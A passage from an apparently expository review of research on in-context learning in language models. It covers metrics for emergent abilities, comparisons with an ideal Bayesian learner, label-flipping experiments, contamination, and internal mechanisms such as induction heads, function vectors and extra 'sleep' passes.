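The choice of metric does not explain every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of models on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice questions, at successive points in training. Besides accuracy, the tests used two continuous measures: the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve markedly only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in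 Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the metric explanation also fails on other tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

Chance also affects the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. The models' scores still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token. If models of the same size can turn out well or badly by chance, an experiment with one model per size may show a jump at one size when a second run would show it at another.

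A smooth average can also hide real jumps. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks the average loss into losses on individual tokens. If a model learns each token abruptly, but different tokens at different stages, the average loss will still decline smoothly.

Whether a metric should give partial credit depends on its purpose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that the dispute is also about what counts as mastering a task. Someone who needs the correct total on an invoice can't use one with only nine of its ten digits right. But a comparison of how much two models learned from the same examples should include a measure that gives partial credit, because an all-or-nothing measure may miss the small model's progress entirely.

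### Distance from an ideal learner

All these comparisons are between models. A more demanding standard is the best performance any learner could achieve from the same examples. Calculating this requires knowing exactly how the tasks are generated, so researchers use artificial tasks.

In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) trained small transformers to predict the next value of a noisy curve from earlier points. Each prompt used a new curve, made by adding waves of up to ten frequencies. The ideal learner, which has the lowest possible average error on this task, was a Bayesian method that was given the process that generated the curves. It weighed every possible number of waves by how well that number fitted the points so far.

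The design nearly removes the problem of larger models starting with higher scores. The curves are random and equally likely to go up or down, so the best guess before seeing any points is always zero. A larger model can't know the curve in advance, so any advantage has to come from how it uses the examples.

For accuracy targets that took up to about 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal learner. The excess grew to about 20% for harder targets and 45% for the hardest. Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with standard statistical methods that select a single number of waves. It did better than these methods with few examples but worse with many. On demanding targets, it fell short in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

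They explain the pattern by splitting the model's error into two parts. One is the error that even the ideal learner would make, which shrinks as examples accumulate. The other is the model's own excess error, which in their experiments levelled off above zero. If the ideal error after t examples is roughly C/√t and the excess is a constant e, then reaching a total error of q takes

t = C² / (q − e)²

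examples, against C²/q² for the ideal learner. The table uses this approximation with C set to 1.

| Target error | Ideal learner | Excess error of 0.02 | Excess error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 31 | 28 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 157 | 124 |
| 0.04 | 625 | 2,500 | 1,112 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | never | 10,000 |

When the target is easy, the excess has little effect on how many examples are needed. That number grows without limit as the target approaches the excess, and no number of examples is enough to reach a target below it.

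Joo and Klabjan then scaled the model's depth, width and number of attention units together by factors of 0.5, 2 and 3. Larger models had less excess error, but that error still did not shrink towards zero as the number of examples grew. In the table, a larger model moves from the third column towards the fourth. It needs fewer examples to reach any given target, with the greatest reduction for strict targets, but the gap between it and the ideal learner still widens as the targets get harder.

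This is fairly direct evidence that larger models can make better use of examples, apart from any head start. It comes from small models of four sizes at one level of noise, trained only on curves of this kind, so it may not apply to language models trained on the web.

The paper also argues that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, so more data and larger models are unlikely to fix it. The proof assumes that the excess error stays above some positive level after a certain number of examples. These transformers behaved that way, but another design might not. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) reports a possible exception. As the number of training tasks grew, the excess error of a simplified transformer levelled off above zero, while that of a selective state space model, a different type of network, fell almost to zero. The experiment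 increased the number of training tasks, not the number of examples in the prompt, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that some of the inefficiency may come from the type of network.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 distinguish more explicitly between what a model gains from training and what it gains from the prompt. In *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, extra training tasks make it easier to find a good general procedure for learning from a prompt, but the model still gets its information about each new function only from the examples in the prompt. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* adds that structure shared across the training tasks can reduce the number of examples each new prompt needs. Neither result is directly about natural language.

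Prior knowledge can steepen a learning curve as well as raise it, which complicates the contrast between starting higher and learning faster. Suppose two people have to work out a hidden formula from exact points on its graph. One knows that the graph is a straight line and needs two points, while the other knows only that it is a polynomial of degree nine or less and may need ten. Before the first point, neither can predict anything about this particular graph, so they start at the same level. The first person's curve is much steeper, but only because that person knew more about the kind of problem.

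## Do the examples teach a task or only identify it?

On ordinary language tasks, the examples in a prompt mostly show the model which task to do and add little to its ability to do it. When researchers change the labels so that recognising the task is no longer enough, larger models usually adopt the new labels better than smaller ones. This suggests that size improves a model's ability to learn a task from examples, as well as the range of tasks it already knows. But in most of these experiments, models only had to attach new labels to distinctions they already knew.

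### What a hundred French sentences can teach

Brown and colleagues pointed out that no one could learn French from a dozen word pairs. A hundred translated sentences would not be enough either. At about 15 words each, they contain 1,500 words of French, many of them repeats of "le" and "de", and the next sentence to translate will probably contain words that are not in the prompt. Yet examples do raise translation scores, so they must help in some way other than teaching French.

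nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, found an explanation in a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell on how to write prompts for GPT-3, and in follow-up experiments by a blogger called janus. Attempts to reproduce OpenAI's translation results showed that GPT-3, when it failed without examples, often hadn't tried to translate at all. It produced a blank line, for instance, or repeated the French. The usual measure of translation quality, BLEU, runs from 0 to 1 and gives such an answer almost nothing. janus suspected that examples made GPT-3 more likely to attempt a translation, without making the attempts any better, and the results seemed to confirm this.

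An average score doesn't show whether examples taught the model a task or only identified it. Suppose a model scores 0.40 on each sentence it tries to translate and 0 on the rest. If it attempts 40% of the sentences when given no examples and 95% when given some, its average rises from 0.16 to 0.38, although its translations are no better.

janus also found that once a prompt made the task clear enough, further examples added nothing, even if the clear prompt had no examples in it. A single example could do harm, because GPT-3 sometimes treated the content of the example sentence as relevant to the next one. Several unrelated sentences made it clearer that each was a separate item.

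Larger models were better at working out the task from examples, but also from an instruction alone. The instruction accounted for a larger share of their few-shot improvement over a prompt with no information about the task, and the examples accounted for a smaller share. A higher few-shot score may therefore reflect improvement both in doing the task and in guessing which task the tester has in mind. nostalgebraist complained that people tend to attribute the whole increase to doing the task better.

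This evidence is strongest for translation. janus suspected that unclear zero-shot prompts explained most of OpenAI's translation gains, but called for much more extensive testing. nostalgebraist published the post as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed everything in it.

### How many examples does recognition take?

Xie and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022). In their theory, as described on the Stanford AI Lab blog, each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that covers things like its topic and format. To predict the document well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Given a few-shot prompt, the model infers the concept the examples share, such as sorting news by topic.

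Every part of an example provides evidence for this inference, including the kind of text, the possible answers, the layout and the pairing of texts with answers. The transitions between examples add noise, because real documents rarely jump from a Finnish company's revenue to an American football match. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the model settles on the right answer as examples accumulate if the evidence outweighs the noise. They also trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial text with hidden concepts, and both became able to learn in context.

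The Bayesian equation for the log-odds of the right task, from the discussion of learning curves, can be rearranged to give the number of examples:

examples needed = ln(target odds / prior odds) / ln(likelihood ratio per example)

The prior odds are the odds the model gives to the right task before it sees any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a typical example is under the right task than under the alternatives. The target odds are how certain the model has to become. For target odds of 10 to 1, the formula gives these results, rounded up to whole examples.

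| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 to 50 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 16 | 4 |
| Zero | Any | Never reaches the target |

In the first row, the odds have to grow 10,000-fold. Each example multiplies them by four, so the model needs seven examples, which multiply the odds by 16,384. Six would multiply them by only 4,096. In the last row, the model can't recognise the task however many examples it sees, because the task is not among the possibilities it considers.

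Model size could affect any of the three terms. A larger model may have retained more examples of a task from pretraining, which would raise its prior odds. It may be better at telling similar tasks apart, which would raise the likelihood ratio. It may also perform the identified task better, so that it can reach a given score with less certainty about which task is the right one. Suppose the goal is a score of 75%, and a model gets nothing right if it picks the wrong task. A model that scores 95% on the right task needs odds of 3.75 to 1, while one that scores 80% needs 15 to 1. With the prior and likelihood ratio from the first row, the better model needs six examples and the other needs seven.

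You can't tell from the number of examples alone which term has changed, but fitting the whole learning curve, as Arora and colleagues did, can help to separate the terms. For the small models they trained on artificial text, the fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be when the five sources are equally common. The Bayesian curve also predicted best. When fitted to the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest with a typical error of about 5% of the average value, compared with 6% for the best alternative. This advantage disappeared on seven existing models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, in tests that included two multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks. In those tests, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant.

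There is also evidence that language models are not consistent Bayesians. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites a 2024 paper by Falck and colleagues as showing that in-context learning breaks a consistency condition that Bayesian inference must satisfy. The formula may still approximately describe a model's behaviour, but a fitted prior does not directly measure what the model knows.

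Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. They assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and proved, under mild further conditions, that a model can pick up these tasks efficiently from a prompt, even if the prompt looks quite unlike the pretraining text. The proof applies only to tasks in that mixture, so what a model does with other tasks remains an open question.

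Wider coverage may also have a drawback. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analysed pretraining data with heavy tails, in which rare and extreme cases have more weight. Such data helped a model select the right task when conditions changed, but made it generalise less well, especially from little data.

### Random labels

If examples only identify the task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters and two methods of getting answers from each. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice questions, and each prompt normally had 16 examples. They compared prompts whose examples had correct labels with prompts whose labels were picked at random from the permitted ones, so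 a glowing film review might be labelled "negative".

Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. A conventional program trained from scratch on random labels would learn nothing useful, so the models must have learned most of the connection between texts and labels before they were given the examples.

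Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the examples to see which mattered. Replacing the usual inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tested. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

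Scores also rose little after the first eight examples, whether the labels were correct or random. Min and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to show the inputs, labels and format, and that further examples mainly help show which label goes with which input. If the models make little use of that pairing, adding examples will soon stop improving their scores much. This could explain why GPT-3 gained so little on SuperGLUE after its first example.

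The experiment tested the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the 26 datasets. The averages also understate how much labels mattered in some cases. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, labels that were always wrong preserved 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions but lowered the score on classification by nearly 10%.

### New labels for familiar categories

Random labels show how much a model can do by recognizing the task, but not whether it could also learn from the examples. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to measure the two separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, using 16 classification datasets and three kinds of label.

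| Labels in the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Correct, such as "positive" and "negative" | Recognition and learning |
| The same words, assigned at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract, such as 0 and 1, assigned consistently | Learning only |

The prompts with abstract labels contained no description of the task. Numbers can still carry associations (0 suggests "negative"), so Pan and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt. For example, 0 might mean a positive review in one prompt and a negative one in the next.

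They tested GPT-3 at 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's OPT at 350 million to 66 billion and its LLaMA at 7 billion to 65 billion, with up to 32 examples. With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every size and with every number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with only eight examples, and larger models did not do much better.

Abstract labels gave a very different result. Small models scored about the same regardless of the number of examples, while large models improved with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the correct words. The largest LLaMA also improved but still scored lower than it did with the correct words.

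The results also help explain the small effect of random labels in the 2022 experiment. Most of those tests used models with at most 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between correct and random labels was small under these conditions but grew with more parameters and more examples.

This is some of the best evidence that larger models' few-shot gains don't come entirely from recognizing the task. Larger models had an advantage with abstract labels but not with random ones, the opposite of what recognition alone should produce.

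But the models did not have to learn much. To label film reviews 0 or 1, a model only has to identify a distinction it has already learned, between favourable and unfavourable reviews, and match each number to a side. Performance with abstract labels rose less steeply when the task was to judge how one sentence bears on another, which is harder than telling positive from negative. Pan and colleagues concede that a model may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

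### Reversed labels

A harder test is to give the model labels that contradict what it learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but marked the model's answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would score as well as usual, while one that followed them would score far below 50%. They used six two-class tasks with 100 questions each, and every prompt had 16 examples per class.

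The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in its examples to 22.5% with every label reversed. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell no lower than about 50%, even with 175 billion parameters, so the examples could offset its prior knowledge but not override it.

That comparison is hard to interpret because OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM is more useful because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data and method. With reversed labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, the same models with further training on instructions, never fell clearly below chance.

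Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". This lowered the scores of small models much more than those of large ones, and large models gained more from additional examples. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM were near chance with eight examples per class, while the 540-billion version scored well above chance. Instruction training also helped, as the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion version.

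So instruction training made models better at learning meaningless labels and worse at accepting reversed ones. The reversed-label test measures how strongly a model favors the usual meanings, as well as how much it learns from each example. In the Bayesian formula, a model that strongly favors the usual meaning of "positive" gives very low prior odds to the reversed meaning. It therefore needs more examples to accept the reversal, even if it learns as much from each one as any other model. GPT-3, for example, could not reverse familiar labels in this experiment but handled abstract ones well in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

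A large model may also follow reversed labels because it is sensitive to everything in the prompt, including mistakes. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, studied this in simplified transformers, where size determined how many features of the input a model could use. Small models kept to the most important features. Larger ones also used minor features, and took in more noise with them. In one of their settings, if the minor features are irrelevant to the task, the larger model's additional error is roughly

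additional features × (signal strength + label noise) / number of examples.

Doubling the number of examples would halve this handicap. If the minor features matter, the larger model has an advantage because it uses them, so the theory doesn't predict that small models are better in general.

Shi and colleagues then tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, with 16 examples per prompt, and reversed a growing share of the labels. The larger models scored higher when all the labels were correct, but their scores fell more as more labels were reversed. In a separate test, the team added an irrelevant sentence to each film review. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave most of its attention to the review, while the 70-billion version attended to both the review and the added sentence.

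Whether a learner should follow reversed labels depends on how many of the labels are reversed. If all 16 are, an ideal learner would conclude that the words have swapped meanings and follow the labels. If only two are, it would ignore them because they are probably mistakes. Falling accuracy on reversed labels is therefore good evidence of learning only when the reversal is consistent. Sensitivity to the labels might also explain some of the cases in which examples made large models less accurate.

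### Tests on newer models

Krishna Kumar repeated the reversed-label test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, labelled 90.4% of short film reviews correctly without examples, 92.5% with eight correct examples and 47.4% with eight examples whose labels were reversed. Across eight tasks, average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with correct examples and 52.8% with reversed labels.

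The results don't establish Krishna Kumar's conclusion that prompts cannot override the usual meanings of labels in models of this size. The paper's main measure, the "override rate", is exactly zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which no answer can do. The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. A score of 47.4% on a two-way task means the model followed the reversed labels about half the time. Its accuracy on reviews dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one reversed example but by more than 40 after eight, so it might have dropped further with the 32 that Wei and colleagues used.

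Other results from 2025 disagree about how well small models cope with reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on tasks about understanding a given text. Models that relied on attention improved most as the number of examples grew. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting did very badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. Methods that also changed the model's parameters did significantly better. The size at which models become able to reverse a label probably depends on the task, the number of examples and how the developers trained the model.

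None of these tests requires a model to learn a new distinction. de Wynter (2025) came closer in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, with nine tasks that used strings of symbols instead of ordinary language. One task was to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s had an even number of zeros, and another was to check a route through a maze. de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 with up to 100 examples and several styles of prompt.

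On seven of the nine tasks, the best average score came with 50 or 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests provide. The examples also became more important than the instructions. When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, accuracy was low with few examples, but with enough of them it came close to the accuracy with a proper description.

Part of this improvement came from learning the answer format. On one maze task, when the prompt included no description, models averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the 9% mostly reflects answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors. The models also learned something about the mazes, but much less than the 68-point rise suggests.

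They also learned some tasks much better than others. The best average accuracy was 94% for finding a fixed pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a complete route through a maze, although in theory the same simple kind of machine can solve both. Accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, and it fell most with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is genuine learning but not robust.

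Simple statistical programs beat the models' average performance on half the tasks where de Wynter compared them. But the programs were trained on 2,000 examples and the models were given at most 100, so the comparison doesn't measure sample efficiency.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the four models differed in many other ways. But the gaps between them narrowed as the number of examples grew. If this holds more widely, comparisons that use only a few examples will exaggerate how much models differ in what they can eventually learn from a prompt. De Wynter didn't test reasoning models, but expects them to do better while remaining inconsistent across tasks. None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026, so how they would do is still unknown.

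Other recent work supports an answer between pure recognition and pure learning. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but doesn't amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two processes to different attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the explanation for in-context learning as unsettled, even for the simple mathematical tasks on which it works. It cites transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples that failed when the prompts came from a different distribution. A model that had learned the standard fitting method should still have succeeded.

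### Contamination

Contamination means that test material appears in a model's training data. It is the extreme case of task coverage, because the model was trained on the actual questions, perhaps with their answers. A contaminated model may need no examples, and then we cannot tell from its score how it would learn a new task.

Contamination can distort a comparison of model sizes in either direction. A larger model can retain more of the same text, so it may benefit more from a leaked test. If it recalls the answers without examples, its score starts high and has little room to rise, which makes it look like a poor learner. If it recalls them only after a few questions in the test's distinctive format, its score jumps and it looks like a very fast learner.

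Less direct forms of overlap with the training data also affect performance. Razeghi and colleagues, whose work the Stanford AI Lab blog summarises, gave GPT-J arithmetic problems and counted how often the numbers in them appeared in its pretraining data. The model did much better on problems with common numbers. This held for different numbers of examples in the prompt, and even when "#" replaced the word "times". The model need not have seen those exact problems. Its ability to multiply was a matter of degree, and depended on how common the numbers were in the pretraining data.

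de Wynter generated new test strings and deliberately mislabelled 5% of them, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%. All four models scored 95% or 96% at best on finding a pattern in a string. de Wynter considers contamination a possible explanation, since those strings used only the letters a, b and c, but thinks that good scores on other tasks count against it.

A model tested on new strings can't rely on memorised answers, but it may still recognise the task. Checking whether a string has an even number of zeros is a textbook problem in computer science, and it probably appeared in the pretraining data of all four models. Similarly, abstract and reversed labels make memorised answers useless, but the underlying distinction is still familiar.

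### Is human learning any different?

One might object that people also learn from a few examples mostly by recognition, as when an adult picks up a card game in ten minutes. If recognition counts as learning in people, it seems unfair not to count it in a language model.

The objection is right that every learner needs prior knowledge. There are 1,024 different strings of ten 0s and 1s. Suppose someone sees 100 of them, each labelled "yes" if it has an even number of zeros and "no" otherwise. The labels fit the even-zeros rule, but they also fit every other rule that gives the same answers on those 100 strings, whatever answers it gives on the remaining 924. The examples alone give no reason to prefer the simple rule, so a person or model that chooses it must already have favoured rules of that kind.

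Recognition in this broad sense is therefore part of all few-shot learning, and finding it in a language model doesn't make the model unlike a person. But retrieving a whole rule still differs from assembling one from familiar parts. The Stanford AI Lab blog describes a test by Rong in which the examples labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. GPT-3 did almost perfectly, although it is unlikely to have seen that labelling scheme in pretraining. The blog suggests that the model combined familiar categories with a familiar general operation, such as swapping labels. A Bayesian learner that can combine parts in this way gives a small but positive prior probability to a huge number of tasks it has never seen.

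A learner needs few extra examples to overcome a low prior. If each example favors the correct rule by a likelihood ratio of 4, a rule with prior odds a million times lower takes about ten more examples to identify. But a rule that the learner can't form at all has a prior of zero, and no number of examples will identify it. How quickly a person or a model learns a strange new task may therefore depend more on whether they can form the rule at all than on how unlikely it seemed at first.

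## What inside a larger model could make it learn faster from examples?

Depth is the best-supported reason why a larger model might learn more from the same examples. Larger models usually have more layers, and several known ways of using a prompt require more than one layer. The parameter count may matter less. In an experiment from November 2026, language models learned more from their context when they made extra passes through the same layers, with under 2% more parameters. But depth helps only if the training data leads a model to use its context.

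### Copying what came next

The simplest known mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head, which sits in an earlier layer and records at each position the token before it. The table shows those records for a sequence of six random words, treating each word as one token.

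| Position | Token | Record of the token before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | fox | lamp |
| 3 | river | fox |
| 4 | nine | river |
| 5 | chalk | nine |
| 6 | fox | chalk |

The current token is "fox", at position 6. The induction head compares it with the records and finds a match at position 3. It attends to that position and raises the probability of the token there, "river". Because the words are random, the model can't have learned in pretraining that "river" follows "fox". The same procedure works for any pair of tokens.

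An induction head can only search records that an earlier layer has written, so an ordinary model needs at least two layers to form one. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little from context. When they changed the architecture so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, one-layer models began to learn from context too. In small models built only from attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

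The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues didn't disable heads in their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They relied mainly on evidence that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same stage of training. They also found that some induction heads in the largest model matched text by meaning. In one test, each line named a month or a colour and then an animal or a fruit, and a number labelled that combination of categories, so "July bird" was 0 and "blue pear" was 3. When the model had to give the number, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination.

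Induction heads explain how a model can use a prompt, but not why a larger model would use it better. Models with only two layers already have them, and by the team's measure of in-context learning, those models gained about as much from context as the 13-billion-parameter model did.

### An internal summary of the task

A function vector is a list of numbers, produced inside a model, that summarises the task in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted these vectors from models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. To get the vector for antonyms, they gave a model many prompts containing pairs of opposites, averaged the output of each of a few influential attention heads across the prompts, and summed the averages. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and added the vector to its activations about a third of the way through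 the layers.

The model often produced the opposite of the new word. Across six tasks, including translating words into French and naming capital cities, the vectors raised the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. The test used only questions that the model could answer with ten examples in the prompt. Adding a vector in the late layers had far less effect. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, rather than performing the task itself.

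This looks more like task recognition than task learning, since the later layers must already be able to find opposites. But adding vectors sometimes produced a new task that combined the old ones, which is one way a model might build an unfamiliar task from familiar ones.

Function vectors seem to matter more in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different attention heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In the smallest model, the heads that produce function vectors and the induction heads were about equally important. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that contributed little to function vectors lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector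 heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

However, the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the improvement in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models. Few-shot scores and this loss measure, the two common ways of measuring in-context learning, therefore depend partly on different mechanisms. That may be one reason why few-shot scores rose with model size in the GPT-3 experiments while the loss measure stayed flat.

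Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000, generally in slightly deeper layers. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none became induction heads later. They speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model develop the more complex function-vector heads.

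Even so, larger models did not consistently have stronger function vectors. The strongest heads were in two mid-sized models, with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, while the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the size of each head may matter more than the total number of parameters, since those two models had unusually large heads. Scores in Todd and colleagues' tests did not consistently rise with model size either. With a function vector and no examples, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 57.1% on the six tasks and a 6-billion-parameter one scored 57.5%.

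### Learning steps across the layers

Attention layers can also do something close to gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a model's parameters in small, repeated steps. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can do the equivalent of one such step on the examples in a prompt, without changing its own parameters.

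Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The learner has to find the multiplier w. It starts with w = 0, and each step of gradient descent changes its estimate to

w + (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − w xᵢ) xᵢ.

Here N is the number of examples, η is the step size, and the term in brackets is the current error on each example. In the first step the errors are the yᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x). Simplified attention computes the same kind of sum, weighting each example's answer by how well its input matches the new one. Later layers can repeat this on the remaining errors. With η = 0.2 and a new input of x = 3, the estimates are as follows.

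| Layers | Estimate of w | Prediction for x = 3 | Distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.625 | 0.375 |

All the rows use the same two examples, which are enough for a three-layer learner to get within 1 of the right answer but not for a two-layer one. Extra layers can therefore improve sample efficiency without adding knowledge.

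Von Oswald and colleagues also checked whether training produces this procedure. They trained a single layer on regression problems like this one, but with ten input numbers, and it ended up with essentially the parameters they had worked out by hand. Models with several layers generally did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their behaviour closely matched an improved version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. The resemblance was weaker with standard attention, and the team says its findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression problems.

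Researchers disagree about which algorithm such models learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which needs fewer steps because it also uses information about how the slope of the error changes. On either account, the model improves its answer in stages through successive layers. Neither result shows that a large language model does this when it sorts film reviews or translates a sentence.

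### Depth without more parameters

More complex searches through a prompt probably need more layers too. If "A" points to "B" and "B" points to "C", finding where "A" leads takes two lookups, one after the other. A longer chain needs more attention layers, though the number seems to grow only with the logarithm of the chain's length. A model that uses function vectors also needs some layers to work out the task and others to carry it out.

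Ordinary comparisons of model size can't isolate the effect of depth, because developers usually increase depth and width together. Olsson and colleagues compared models ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and the largest model's layers were also ten times as wide as the smallest's. But larger models aren't always deeper. In the Pythia family, which Yin and Steinhardt tested, the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. A cleaner experiment would make a model effectively deeper while leaving its parameters almost unchanged.

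Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*. Their models process text in windows of 256 tokens. Within a window, the model predicts each token with the usual single pass through its layers. At the end of the window, it runs the whole window through the same layers one or three more times. These extra passes, which the team calls sleep, produce no text but revise the stored numbers that attention reads from earlier positions. A small added component, which accounts for most of the extra parameters, determines how much of each old number to keep.

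During training, only the predictions from the normal pass count towards the loss. The extra passes can lower the loss only by making a window more useful for predicting the text after it, so training favours passes that do this.

The main test used models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens and then adapted to contexts of about 16,000 tokens. The test used code from 13 software projects begun in 2025, after the training data was released. The models predicted the last 256 tokens of each sequence from varying amounts of the preceding code. To match the loss the baseline reached with about 16,000 tokens of context, a model that made two passes in total needed fewer than 8,000 (2.10 times fewer), and one that made four needed fewer than 7,000 (2.39 times fewer). Most of the benefit came from the first extra pass.

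The models with extra passes did worse than the baseline in the first window, before they had slept. They also did slightly worse on six standard tests with questions too short to trigger sleep, where the four-pass model averaged 58.55% and the baseline 58.95%. After training on three times as much text, the averages were 61.25% and 62.31%. Better starting performance therefore can't explain why the models with extra passes learned more from their context.

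Few-shot tests gave similar results. They included reversing words, classifying questions with randomly assigned numbers as labels, and sorting film reviews labelled "foo" and "bar". The baseline often stopped improving with more examples, while the models with extra passes kept improving. On some tasks two passes did at least as well as four, and small changes in format had large effects on the word puzzles, so the team relied more on the loss results.

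The comparison did not hold computation constant, since training with four passes takes about four times as much computation as training the baseline on the same text. A baseline that used the same extra computation for more parameters or more training text might have closed the gap, but the team didn't test one. The team also tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, only for the baseline, so the models with extra passes may not have reached their best performance. When the model is in use, the extra passes mainly lengthen the wait before the first token, roughly in proportion to the number of passes. After a prompt of 128,000 tokens, writing the rest of the answer took only 2.6% longer with two passes and 7.6% longer with four.

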